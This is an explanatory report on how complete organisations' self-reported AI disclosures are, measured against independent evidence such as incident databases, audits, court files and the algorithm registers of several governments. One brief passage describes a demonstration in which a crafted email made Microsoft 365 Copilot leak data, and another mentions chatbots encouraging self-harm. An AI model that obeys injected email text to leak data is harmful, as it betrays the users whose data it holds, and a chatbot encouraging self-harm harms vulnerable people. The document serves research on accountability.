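# How complete are self-reported AI disclosures compared with independently compiled evidence?

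## What is being compared?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) write most of the accounts of what it does. Cities list the algorithms they run. Carmakers send crash reports to regulators, and listed companies warn investors about risks. AI laboratories publish test results with new models, as well as promises about how they will handle dangerous ones. These are all self-reports, which are disclosures an organisation makes about its own systems or conduct, whether or not the law requires them. Recent laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York rely heavily on self-reports.

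Independent evidence is information about the same systems or conduct from someone the organisation does not control, such as a journalist, an auditor or a court. To compare it with a self-report, a researcher needs a reference list of cases that outsiders have compiled. Coverage is the share of cases on that list that also appear in the self-report, and the undercount is the share missing from it. If journalists know of 40 failures in a city's software and the city's own report includes 10 of them, coverage is 25% and the undercount is 75%. This calculation leaves out any failures that only the city reported and any that neither side recorded, so an undercount against a reference list can differ a good deal from an undercount against an estimated total.

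### Voluntary or mandated, public or confidential

Self-reports differ in whether a law compels them and in whether the public can read them. That gives four combinations:

- Voluntary and public: a developer publishes a model card, a document describing a model's uses, limits, risks and test results, although no law requires one.
- Mandated and public: a company listed in the United States describes its AI risks in an annual filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which anyone can download.
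- Mandated and confidential: the developer of a very capable general-purpose model reports a serious incident to the EU AI Office, as the EU's AI Act requires.
- Voluntary and confidential: a developer tells a government testing institute about a flaw in an unreleased model, with no duty to do so and no publication afterwards.

Much of the new law on AI incidents falls in the third group. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's incident reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to pool or publish them. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act do not require incident reports to be made public either. A confidential report may be complete, but outsiders cannot check. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when incident records stay inside a developer, outsiders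 cannot analyse them or hold the developer to account.

Voluntary reports have a different weakness. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that without legislation and reporting standards, developers have little reason to admit harms that could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that anyone who sues for damages must first establish a harm, and that they may be able to obtain the company's own written record of harms during litigation. The companies best able to explain a failure therefore have a reason not to write the explanation down. Many do keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, so the information often exists but isn't labelled as an incident.

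A legal duty removes some of that discretion, but the wording of the rule then limits what is disclosed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed reporting schemes in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and concluded that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each have gaps when used alone. Citizen reporting is its term for reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. AI incident databases fall into this category.

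### The incident databases

An AI incident is an event in which someone or something comes to harm, directly or indirectly, because of an AI system. A near miss could have become an incident but did not. Aviation uses "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that substantial damage or loss of life makes an aviation event an "accident", while a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is only an "incident".

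Three public databases do most of the collecting, and all three draw mainly on the press.

McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The first cases came from links that two researchers had gathered. A research assistant searched Google for keywords from those links and read the promising results on the first three pages. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore says that readers should treat the collection as representing "public incidents" and not every incident known to the industry.

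Today anyone can submit a source, and editors decide whether it describes a new event or adds to an existing record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to answer: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge whether the system helped cause the harm, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power usually counts, while one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

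By spring 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents out of 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 report contributions, so his reading has a large influence on what it contains.

The guide ranks primary public documents as the best foundation for a record, and these include company disclosures as well as court filings and regulators' notices. Some entries in the reference list therefore come from companies' own reports. A researcher who leaves them in will count a company's agreement with its own disclosures as evidence that those disclosures are complete.

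The second database is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an open resource independent of government and industry. Members of the public submit cases through AIAAIC's online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and must include links to trusted news, research, investigations or audits. Reviewers check each submission against a user guide. The scope is wider than the AIID's, since a controversy over a system's secrecy can qualify. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the database held more than 1,500 cases in 2024, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports.

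The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Software selects its entries, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". One language model filters out AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It then classifies each article individually, and the event receives the most common classification among its articles. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the event matches one already recorded. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is a looser idea than a near miss.

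Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, several times the AIID's total. The gap reflects differences in how the two databases collect and define cases, and lists compiled from press reports generally tend to favour dramatic events reported in English. Counts also depend on what an editor treats as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and that choice would enormously change a coverage figure.

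*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower collection that covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools and delegated authority. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic demonstrations, and press, legal and regulatory records. They found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records.

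### Evidence from outside the press

Other independent evidence takes more digging, and much of it never reaches a database.

Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents from public bodies. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups file requests, and officials search their files and release what the law allows. These requests reveal an AI system only if somebody knows roughly what to ask for. The laws mostly don't cover private companies, except where their dealings with government leave documents in an agency's files.

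Procurement records are the tenders, contracts and invoices that purchasing offices compile in the course of government buying. An AI system appears in them when an agency pays for it in a transaction that the rules make public. Software written by an agency's own staff may not appear, nor may an AI feature bundled into a product the agency already had.

Litigants and judges create court files, and a case enters them when somebody sues or when a judge notices a problem in the courtroom. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Litigation can force a company to hand over internal documents it would never publish, though a settlement can end that process early.

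Official audits come from public bodies with a right to inspect records. The US Government Accountability Office, for example, has reported on how federal law enforcement agencies use facial recognition. Auditors choose an agency or programme first and then find cases within it, so their lists can cover a narrow subject thoroughly but leave out everything else.

Outside testing can find a failure before anyone is harmed. Academics, security firms and government institutes run the tests, and a case is included when a tester makes the system fail. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues list this as a demonstrated weakness because no source documented harm to a customer. Under the AIID's rules, such a demonstration would normally not be an incident. Tests before release also have limits,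 because some capabilities emerge unexpectedly after a model is in use (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

Whistleblowers are current or former insiders who take information to a regulator, a court or a reporter. Nobody collects this information systematically. A case surfaces when an insider decides to risk their career, and it may include details no outsider could get.

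The main weakness of nearly all these sources is limited access to company information. Popchanovska and colleagues note that engineering fixes, retraining and internal decisions after an incident are usually documented only in unpublished company records. Outsiders may know that an event happened but know less than the company about why.

### Five ways to fall short

Take an imaginary company that runs delivery robots and must report its collisions each year.

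| Shortfall | Hypothetical | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | The company reports nine collisions, and hospital records reveal a tenth. | Lowers it |
| Missing detail | The company reports the tenth collision but leaves out the pedestrian's broken leg. | None, if researchers match by event |
| False statement | The company states that a person was steering when the software was. | None, if researchers match by event |
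| Late report | The law allows 15 days, and the company files after five months. | Depends on the date of the check |
| Case never required | The rule covers public roads, and a robot hits a worker in a private yard. | Lowers it, if the reference list includes private yards |

The last row matters for fairness. A company can leave out the collision in the yard and still comply fully with the law, in which case the gap results from the rule. Securities filings have a large gap of this kind. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of SEC filings with incident databases, could include only companies that file with the SEC. This excluded OpenAI, which did not file but was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

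The shortfalls a researcher finds also depend on how strictly they match cases. *Whose Risks Count?* counts an incident as covered when the company's filing discloses the relevant type of risk, even if the filing never describes the incident. That rule doesn't detect missing details, and a stricter comparison of the texts would count fewer incidents as covered.

### Completeness, accuracy and safety

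A disclosure is complete if it includes every relevant case, whether or not its statements about those cases are accurate. The robot company could list every collision but misdescribe half of them, or describe three truthfully and hide the rest. Outside lists can also be wrong, because the AIID records allegations and the OECD does not verify the articles in its monitor. A mismatch between a disclosure and an outside list is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which one is correct.

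Safety is also a separate matter. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents combines how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. For example, two robot companies might each cover 10 million kilometres a year. The first has one collision per million kilometres and reports all 10. The second has three per million and reports 6 of its 30. Someone who saw only the two reports would think the second company was safer, even though its collision rate is three times as high.

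Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 automated-vehicle crashes with injury or property damage in US regulators' records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The number nearly doubled, but driving was also growing fast. Waymo, a robotaxi operator, announced a cumulative total of 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026.

A company's own disclosures can raise an incident count. The same researchers searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They estimated two such conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 matches included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite entries, one of which drew on a statement OpenAI had published about its own users. A competitor that published no such statement would not have added to the total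 in this way.

Security research produces a similar effect. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 199 came through responsible disclosure, in which someone reports a weakness so that the vendor can fix it. Only two of those 199 involved harm to a real party, compared with 87 of the 92 failures that happened without an attacker. A company that encourages researchers to look for flaws and publishes what they find can therefore build up a long record of flaws that never harmed anyone.

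## How can unreported cases be counted?

Suppose a city publishes an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithmic systems its departments use, with 40 systems on it. Investigators search contracts, court files and released records and find 60 systems, 12 of which are also on the register. A researcher could match the two lists to see how much the register leaves out, use their overlap to estimate how many systems are on neither list, or score the information in the register's entries.

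### Matching the two lists

Matching takes four steps:

1. Give both lists the same scope, meaning the same departments, dates and definition of a system.
2. Merge duplicates within each list.
3. Pair the entries that describe the same system.
4. Divide the number of pairs by the length of the reference list. Here that is 12/60, so coverage is 20% and the undercount is 80%.

Pairing records that describe the same system takes the most judgement, because the register might describe a "permit triage tool" that appears in a contract only under its product name. Researchers can report a range to account for doubtful pairs. If five more pairs were uncertain, coverage would be between 20% (12 of 60) and 28% (17 of 60).

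Merging duplicates also requires a trade-off between leaving some duplicates in and combining separate incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* combined records from the three main incident databases by first joining those that shared an identifier or a link to the same article. It then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to decide which ones described the same incident. It instructed the model to keep records apart when unsure, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident. However, if an incident missing from the self-report appears twice on the reference list, it counts as two omissions.

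How strictly researchers match incidents to disclosures can change the result more than any of this. In the same study, the share of incidents missing from companies' financial filings was 50% when matched by 24 types of risk, 42% when matched by seven broader groups, and 26% when a mention of any AI harm counted as a match.

The investigators' list is incomplete too, since they missed the 28 systems that appear only on the register.

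### Estimating what neither list includes

Those 28 systems help to show how thorough the investigators were. The register has 40 systems, and the investigators found 12 of them, or 30%. If they also found 30% of the systems that aren't on the register, then the 60 systems they found are 30% of all the systems the city uses, and the total is 200.

This method is capture-recapture. In symbols:

N = n1 × n2 / m

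N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of cases on both. For the city, N = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200. Together the lists name 88 different systems (40 + 60 − 12), so an estimated 112 of the 200 are on neither.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* dates this kind of estimate to at least 1787. It became popular more than a century later, mainly among ecologists counting animals. To count people, a survey team may hand out something memorable, such as a brightly coloured bracelet, and a later survey asks people whether they received one. A smaller share who did means a larger estimated population.

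With few matches, the plain formula tends to overshoot, and with no matches at all it cannot give an answer. Chapman's correction reduces the problem by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the city, this gives 41 × 61 / 13 − 1, or about 191. The estimate is still rough, with a standard 95% interval of about 118 to 265, and that interval accounts only for chance. In the plain formula, one more match would lower the total from 200 to 185, and one fewer would raise it to 218.

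The register's 40 systems are 20% of the estimated 200, and the register also covers 20% of the investigators' list. The two percentages are always equal under the plain two-list formula, which rearranges to n1/N = m/n2. The estimate therefore adds a number of missing systems but no new percentage. Anyone who reads the 20% coverage of the list as the register's share of all systems is already relying on the assumptions behind capture-recapture. The two percentages can differ once researchers add a third list or correct for a known bias.

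### Which way the estimate can be wrong

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for using the formula. For the city, they are:

- Independent lists: a system's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other.
- Fixed population: the city neither adds nor retires systems between the two counts.
- Correct matching: researchers recognise every system that is on both lists and pair no others.
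- Equal chance: every system is as likely as any other to appear on a given list.

The table shows the example with one thing changed at a time. The last row covers the separate problem that some entries on the reference list may not belong there.

| Problem | In the example | Formula gives | Without the problem | Estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous cases are on both lists | 8 of the 12 matches are well-known systems | 200 | 424 | Too small |
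| Investigators look for unlisted systems | They report only 4 registered systems, not 12 | 600 | 200 | Too large |
| Systems retire between counts | The city had already retired 10 of the 40 | 200 | 150 | Too large |
| Researchers miss matches | They recognise 8 of the 12 | 300 | 200 | Too large |
| Researchers make false matches | They count 15 when there are 12 | 160 | 200 | Too small |
| The reference list has wrong entries | 10 of the 60 are not algorithmic systems | 200 | 167 | Too large |

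The figure of 424 comes from counting the famous systems separately. Suppose a scandal made eight systems so well known that both lists were bound to include them. Those eight systems are no evidence of how well anyone finds obscure ones, so they are first set aside. That leaves 32 systems on the register, 52 on the investigators' list, and 4 on both, which gives 32 × 52 / 4 = 416. Adding back the eight gives 424, more than twice the simple estimate.

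The same thing happens with disease records. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that severe cases are more likely to be notified. It also notes that when cases on one list are more likely to be on the other, the estimated total is too low and reporting looks more complete than it is. Unequal chances of being recorded cause this error when the same cases are easy to find on both lists. In the French study of homeless deaths, the researchers therefore compared their two lists by gender, age, season and place, and made separate estimates for groups where the lists differed significantly.

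Journalists looking for secret systems cause the opposite error. They may leave out systems the city has already disclosed, even when they come across them, because those are less newsworthy. If only 4 of the 60 systems they report are on the register, the estimated total rises to 600 and coverage falls to 7%, although the register hasn't changed. Such an investigation can prove that systems are missing, but it is a poor basis for calculating what share is missing.

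Both biases can be present at once, and two lists alone can't show which is stronger. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. With a third list, researchers can check whether cases on one list appear on another more often than chance would predict. They must still make an assumption about the cases missing from all three lists, and no data on the lists can test it.

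Estimates of unreported cases based on two overlapping lists depend on whether the lists are independent, as two US government lists of killings by police show. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2015) estimated that, for 2003 to 2009 and 2011, the bureau's own list captured about 49% of the killings, an FBI list captured 46%, and 28% were on neither. Independent lists with those capture rates would miss about the same share, since 51% × 54% is about 28%. Ball and Lum (2015), in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, replied that the true number of killings was probably much greater. It would be if, for example, the killings that attracted the most attention tended to reach both lists.

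A capture-recapture estimate may be wrong even when its output looks normal. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on the activity logs of AI agents, for which a separate program kept the true count. When the logs lost records at random and every record had an exact identifier, the method's 95% intervals contained the true count about 95% of the time. They contained it less often when Theodoro matched records by what the action did, and far less often when some kinds of action were slightly more likely to go unlogged, but the output showed no sign of either problem.

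### Faults in the incident databases

For AI incidents, the reference list is usually one or more of the databases from the previous section. These databases have several faults that affect both coverage figures and estimated totals.

The most basic limitation of incident databases is that they depend on the press. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to be counted. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI was involved, a record has to exist, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If an incident had an 80% chance of passing each filter, it would have only a 26% chance of passing all six. Many incidents have much worse odds. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where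 English is not the main language. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

Companies can also fail to detect cases in the first place. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

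Which incidents reach the databases also depends on who is reading the news. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent the AI Incident Database (AIID) about 84% of its submissions, and most of them had come across an article and passed it on. Some also searched for cases or used translation software to read foreign reports. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, which makes comparisons between companies risky. If the press has reported 50 failures at a famous company and 2 at an obscure one, and the obscure company discloses both, its coverage is 100%, but this may only mean that nobody looked for other failures there.

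Duplicates are a particular problem in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Its software processes articles in a moving four-day window, so a follow-up story published weeks later can become a new incident. The AIID, by contrast, sometimes puts many harms into one record. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, cite one entry that is a study of 8,061 malfunctions of surgical robots over 14 years. As a partial remedy, Paeth and colleagues describe recording repeated failures of the same system as "variants" of one incident.

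Late reporting also distorts counts by year. Among incidents for which *Whose Risks Count?* had both the date the harm began and the database's date, the database's date was a median of 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases it was at least 485 days later. A researcher who compares a company's 2025 report with incidents that a database dates to 2025 will therefore include some harms from earlier years and leave out some from 2025. The counts for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so a coverage figure should come with the date the researcher downloaded the list.

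The databases also differ in what they include. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AIAAIC repository accepts events that could cause harm, but only if they become public. The size of a single database can also be unclear. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives 905 incidents for AIAAIC in May 2024, well below the total that Abercrombie and colleagues reported that year, possibly because the Abercrombie figure includes controversies.

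In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) looked for harms to workers, with a focus on the United States, and found 600 incidents in AIM and 57 in the AIID. Ledford selected incidents differently from the two lists, so these counts don't show that the AIID has a tenth of the cases. AIM has a category for affected workers, and Ledford included every US incident in it from January 2023 to August 2024, of which 35% were future threats. The AIID has no such category, so Ledford searched all 721 of its incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", which produced 126 candidates, and kept only those in which AI had already caused harm or risk at work.

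Finally, Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM's filters let through entries that are not incidents, including trend stories, composite accounts and descriptions of possible weaknesses. A company could not have disclosed these as incidents, so leaving them on the reference list makes the company's coverage look worse than it is.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the overlap between the main AI incident databases, or a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues say that the AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same sources, but give no figure. *Whose Risks Count?* comes closest, with a merged collection of 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 are from the AIID and AIAAIC and another 6,129 are from AIM. A capture-recapture estimate would also require knowing how many of those 2,872 incidents AIM recorded independently. The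 researchers have released their data, which may make that count possible.

Such an estimate would probably be too low, because widely reported incidents are likely to be in all three databases, just as the famous systems in the city example were on both lists. Differing definitions and unrecognised matches would push the estimate up, but probably not enough to offset this. The total would also cover only incidents that had some chance of reaching the press. The credit-scoring model had almost no chance of that, so comparing news-based lists would not reveal it.

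### Scoring documents against a rubric

Some self-reports, such as model cards and safety policies, are documents rather than lists of cases. Researchers check whether these documents contain what they should by using a rubric, a list of items with rules for scoring each one.

Researchers write the scoring rules before they read the documents, so that they can't adjust the rules to fit. For the city's register, a rubric might have ten items, such as each system's purpose, its supplier, the data it uses and whether a person reviews its decisions. The rules must settle borderline cases, such as whether an entry that lists only "administrative data" earns the point for data used. Two people, known as coders, then score the same entries separately, compare their scores and resolve the differences.

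How often the coders agree is a test of the rules, but a raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two coders each judge the same 100 items, and each marks 80 as present. They agree on 90. If they had marked items at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

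κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Without a check like this, a result may depend on who did the reading. Shams and colleagues sorted AIID incidents into those related to diversity and inclusion, those unrelated to it, and those that needed more information. Two researchers read the same 100 incidents and disagreed on 26. After they discussed the differences, the first researcher rechecked all 551 incidents and changed 45 decisions, then changed another 17 after discussions with outside participants.

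Matching also depends on judgments about which people can disagree. When Mengesha and colleagues asked people to judge whether incident records fitted a precisely worded question, the average kappa between raters was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm.

Language models now do much of this work. In *Whose Risks Count?*, one model coded every incident, and a label counted only if the model supported it with an exact quotation from the record. The model's agreement with a human coder, measured by kappa, was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents. A second model checked a tenth of the incidents, and the two models agreed less on who had deployed a system (0.66 to 0.84) than on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90). The human check is more informative because both models came from Anthropic and could make the same mistakes.

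A document that omits an item on the rubric may or may not be breaking a rule. A simple total also weights every item equally, so an entry can score nine out of ten and lack only the item that people affected by the system most need. Rubric scores also don't measure how many entries are missing. All 40 systems on the city's register could score nine out of ten even if the register left out 80% of the systems that investigators found.

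A high score does not mean that the entries are true. If an entry says that a member of staff reviews every decision, the coder awards the point for human review. Someone would have to visit the department or examine its records to find out whether the reviews take place.

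## How complete are public registers of government algorithms?

Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish algorithm registers in September 2020. By 2024, researchers had mapped 69 active repositories of this kind worldwide, as Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory repository and another ten had a voluntary one.

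Das and Guha also checked whether systems on outside lists appear in national registers. Their most useful outside list was Public Sector Tech Watch (PSTW), a catalogue of public-sector technology in Europe. They used software to find pairs of similar records and accepted a pair only if the details indicated that both described the same system.

| Country | Entries in national register | Entries in PSTW | In both | Share of PSTW entries also in register |
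|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 73.8% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21.3% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4.4% |

Norway's result shows that a national register can include most of the systems in an outside catalogue. The low figures are harder to interpret because Das and Guha may have missed matches between records with different names or in different languages, and they don't assume that either list is correct. About 41% of PSTW's entries are pilot projects, which agencies may not have to report to a national register. The Dutch figure of 5.4% therefore doesn't measure the share of reportable systems that Dutch agencies reported.

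### United Kingdom

The UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021, with a template for describing an algorithmic tool and a public repository for completed records. The decision to make the standard compulsory for central government departments was made in February 2024, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The requirement took effect in 2025 for departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers.

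The main independent list is older than the requirement. In February 2023 the legal charity Public Law Project launched a database of 41 tools that government bodies used to make or inform decisions on matters such as policing, benefits and immigration status. By that October the database had 55 tools, according to *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023).

In late 2024 the Guardian reported that many departments had failed to list their AI tools. Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025), in *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, thought the position had improved slightly by October 2025, but said many high-risk systems known to civil-society groups were still missing from the official register. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many systems known to these groups are on the register, so there is no coverage figure.

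The government's own account is more favourable. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that its departments had identified as of March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government met this target and had published 125 records by the time of writing in 2026. Both accounts can be true, because the promise left out departments' associated public bodies and covered only tools that departments had identified themselves, so a tool that a department failed to identify would not count against the target.

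Officials have attributed the pace to a phased roll-out. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out plans to complete the records for organisations already in scope and to bring in more of the public sector, including the remaining arm's-length bodies.

They also cite security. The guidance lets organisations withhold information that could endanger health and safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. The Public Law Project's list includes policing and immigration tools, which are among the most likely to qualify for an exemption. Outsiders cannot tell whether a tool is missing from the register because it is exempt or because the organisation forgot to record it.

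The UK's existing records are thorough. Das and Guha found that they fill in more than 99% of the template fields the researchers compared. The UK register is therefore incomplete mainly because algorithms are missing from it.

### Netherlands

The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022. By mid-2026 it had over ten times as many entries as the UK's, even though the OECD's policy database classes the Dutch register as non-binding (*Algorithm & AI Register*, 2025).

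A large number of entries can hide uneven participation. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Some may have had nothing to register, but the register does not show which ones.

Differences in scope explain part of the small overlap with PSTW. The Dutch standard lets organisations register a system before deploying it but doesn't require them to, and about 91% of the entries describe systems in operation. Many of PSTW's pilots would therefore be missing from the register even if every Dutch organisation registered everything it was using.

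Nieuwenhuizen also found that only 5% of the entries included an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Regulators and campaign groups told her that the published information was of limited use to them. The clearest benefit was inside government, where civil servants filling in an entry had to consider whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks.

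### Canada

Canada's federal government released its first AI register in November 2025. It had pledged to do so in its AI strategy, as CFJC Today's *Ottawa drafting public registry of AI projects as tech spreads through government* describes. The register lists 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

Joanna Redden of Western University had already independently compiled the Canadian Tracking Automated Government register from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the register listed 303 tools and that federal agencies had used 95% of them.

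The official register is longer, but its length is a poor guide to its coverage. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 44% of the register's systems were still in development and only 39%, or about 160, were in production. As in the UK, no one seems to have published a count of the tools on both lists.

The register has at least one conspicuous gap. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to process applications for temporary visas and for study and work permits. Chinook has attracted wide concern, but the register lists no system by that name. *Bureaucratic Silences* acknowledges that the department may have listed it under another name.

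Most of that study concerns what the 409 entries leave out. About 24% do not specify what data the system uses. The entries seldom explain how agencies train staff to interpret a system's output or spot its errors, and many mention no limitations. For example, the entry for the border agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, gives almost no information about how officers review a flag, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is only advice or triggers a mandatory check. The system uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other in the register.

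Since 2019, a separate directive has required federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. *Bureaucratic Silences* cites a finding that only 4%, or about 12, of the 303 tools on Redden's list had a publicly available assessment. Some of the 303 may not have needed one, because the directive covers only systems that automate decisions.

The government said the register would help departments avoid duplicating work. It released the register as a "minimum viable product", or basic first version, and a replacement is due by the end of 2026. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) expect that readers will struggle to trace changes between the two versions unless each system has a permanent identifier.

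### United States

An executive order and the Advancing American AI Act require US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes the inventory questions and combines the agencies' answers.

Early inventories were unreliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 20 agencies that had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five had provided comprehensive information for every use, and the other 15 had submitted some incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

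The combined inventory has since grown from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Some of that growth reflects new AI and some may reflect better reporting, but the totals don't show how much is due to each.

The latest edition also lacks most of the safeguard information for "high-impact" systems, whose output can significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB requires agencies to test such systems, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators and offer a way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of the official file, counts 445 high-impact systems. For each of eight safeguards, the answer is blank for about 71% of these systems. Only 16 are listed as having an established appeal process.

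The 71% figure overstates the failure to report, because agencies had to answer only for high-impact systems already in use. Percentages published by Das, Vashistha and colleagues imply that 227 systems fit that description. Even if the answers for all the other 218 were blank, about 100 of the 227 must also have lacked an answer on each safeguard, so at least 44% of required answers were missing.

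Federal agencies left a question about potential impacts unanswered for 102 high-impact systems in use, 94 of which belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the required safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the department then completed the safeguard fields for 90 systems and moved four others out of use or back to pre-deployment, where the requirements don't apply.

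Together those make 94, which suggests that the department's blanks are late reports. But the blanks were still there in August 2026, when AI Analytics rebuilt its version from OMB's combined file.

Other agencies changed a system's classification, which also removes the duty to answer. FedScoop reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, and that the Department of Energy had done the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools. These decisions may be correct, but the inventory often gives readers no way to judge them. Das, Vashistha and colleagues matched entries across years and found 272 systems that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, 44 of them were no longer in the high-impact category:

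- Agencies moved 28 directly to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them.
- They moved the other 16 to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which required a written reason. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in this category.

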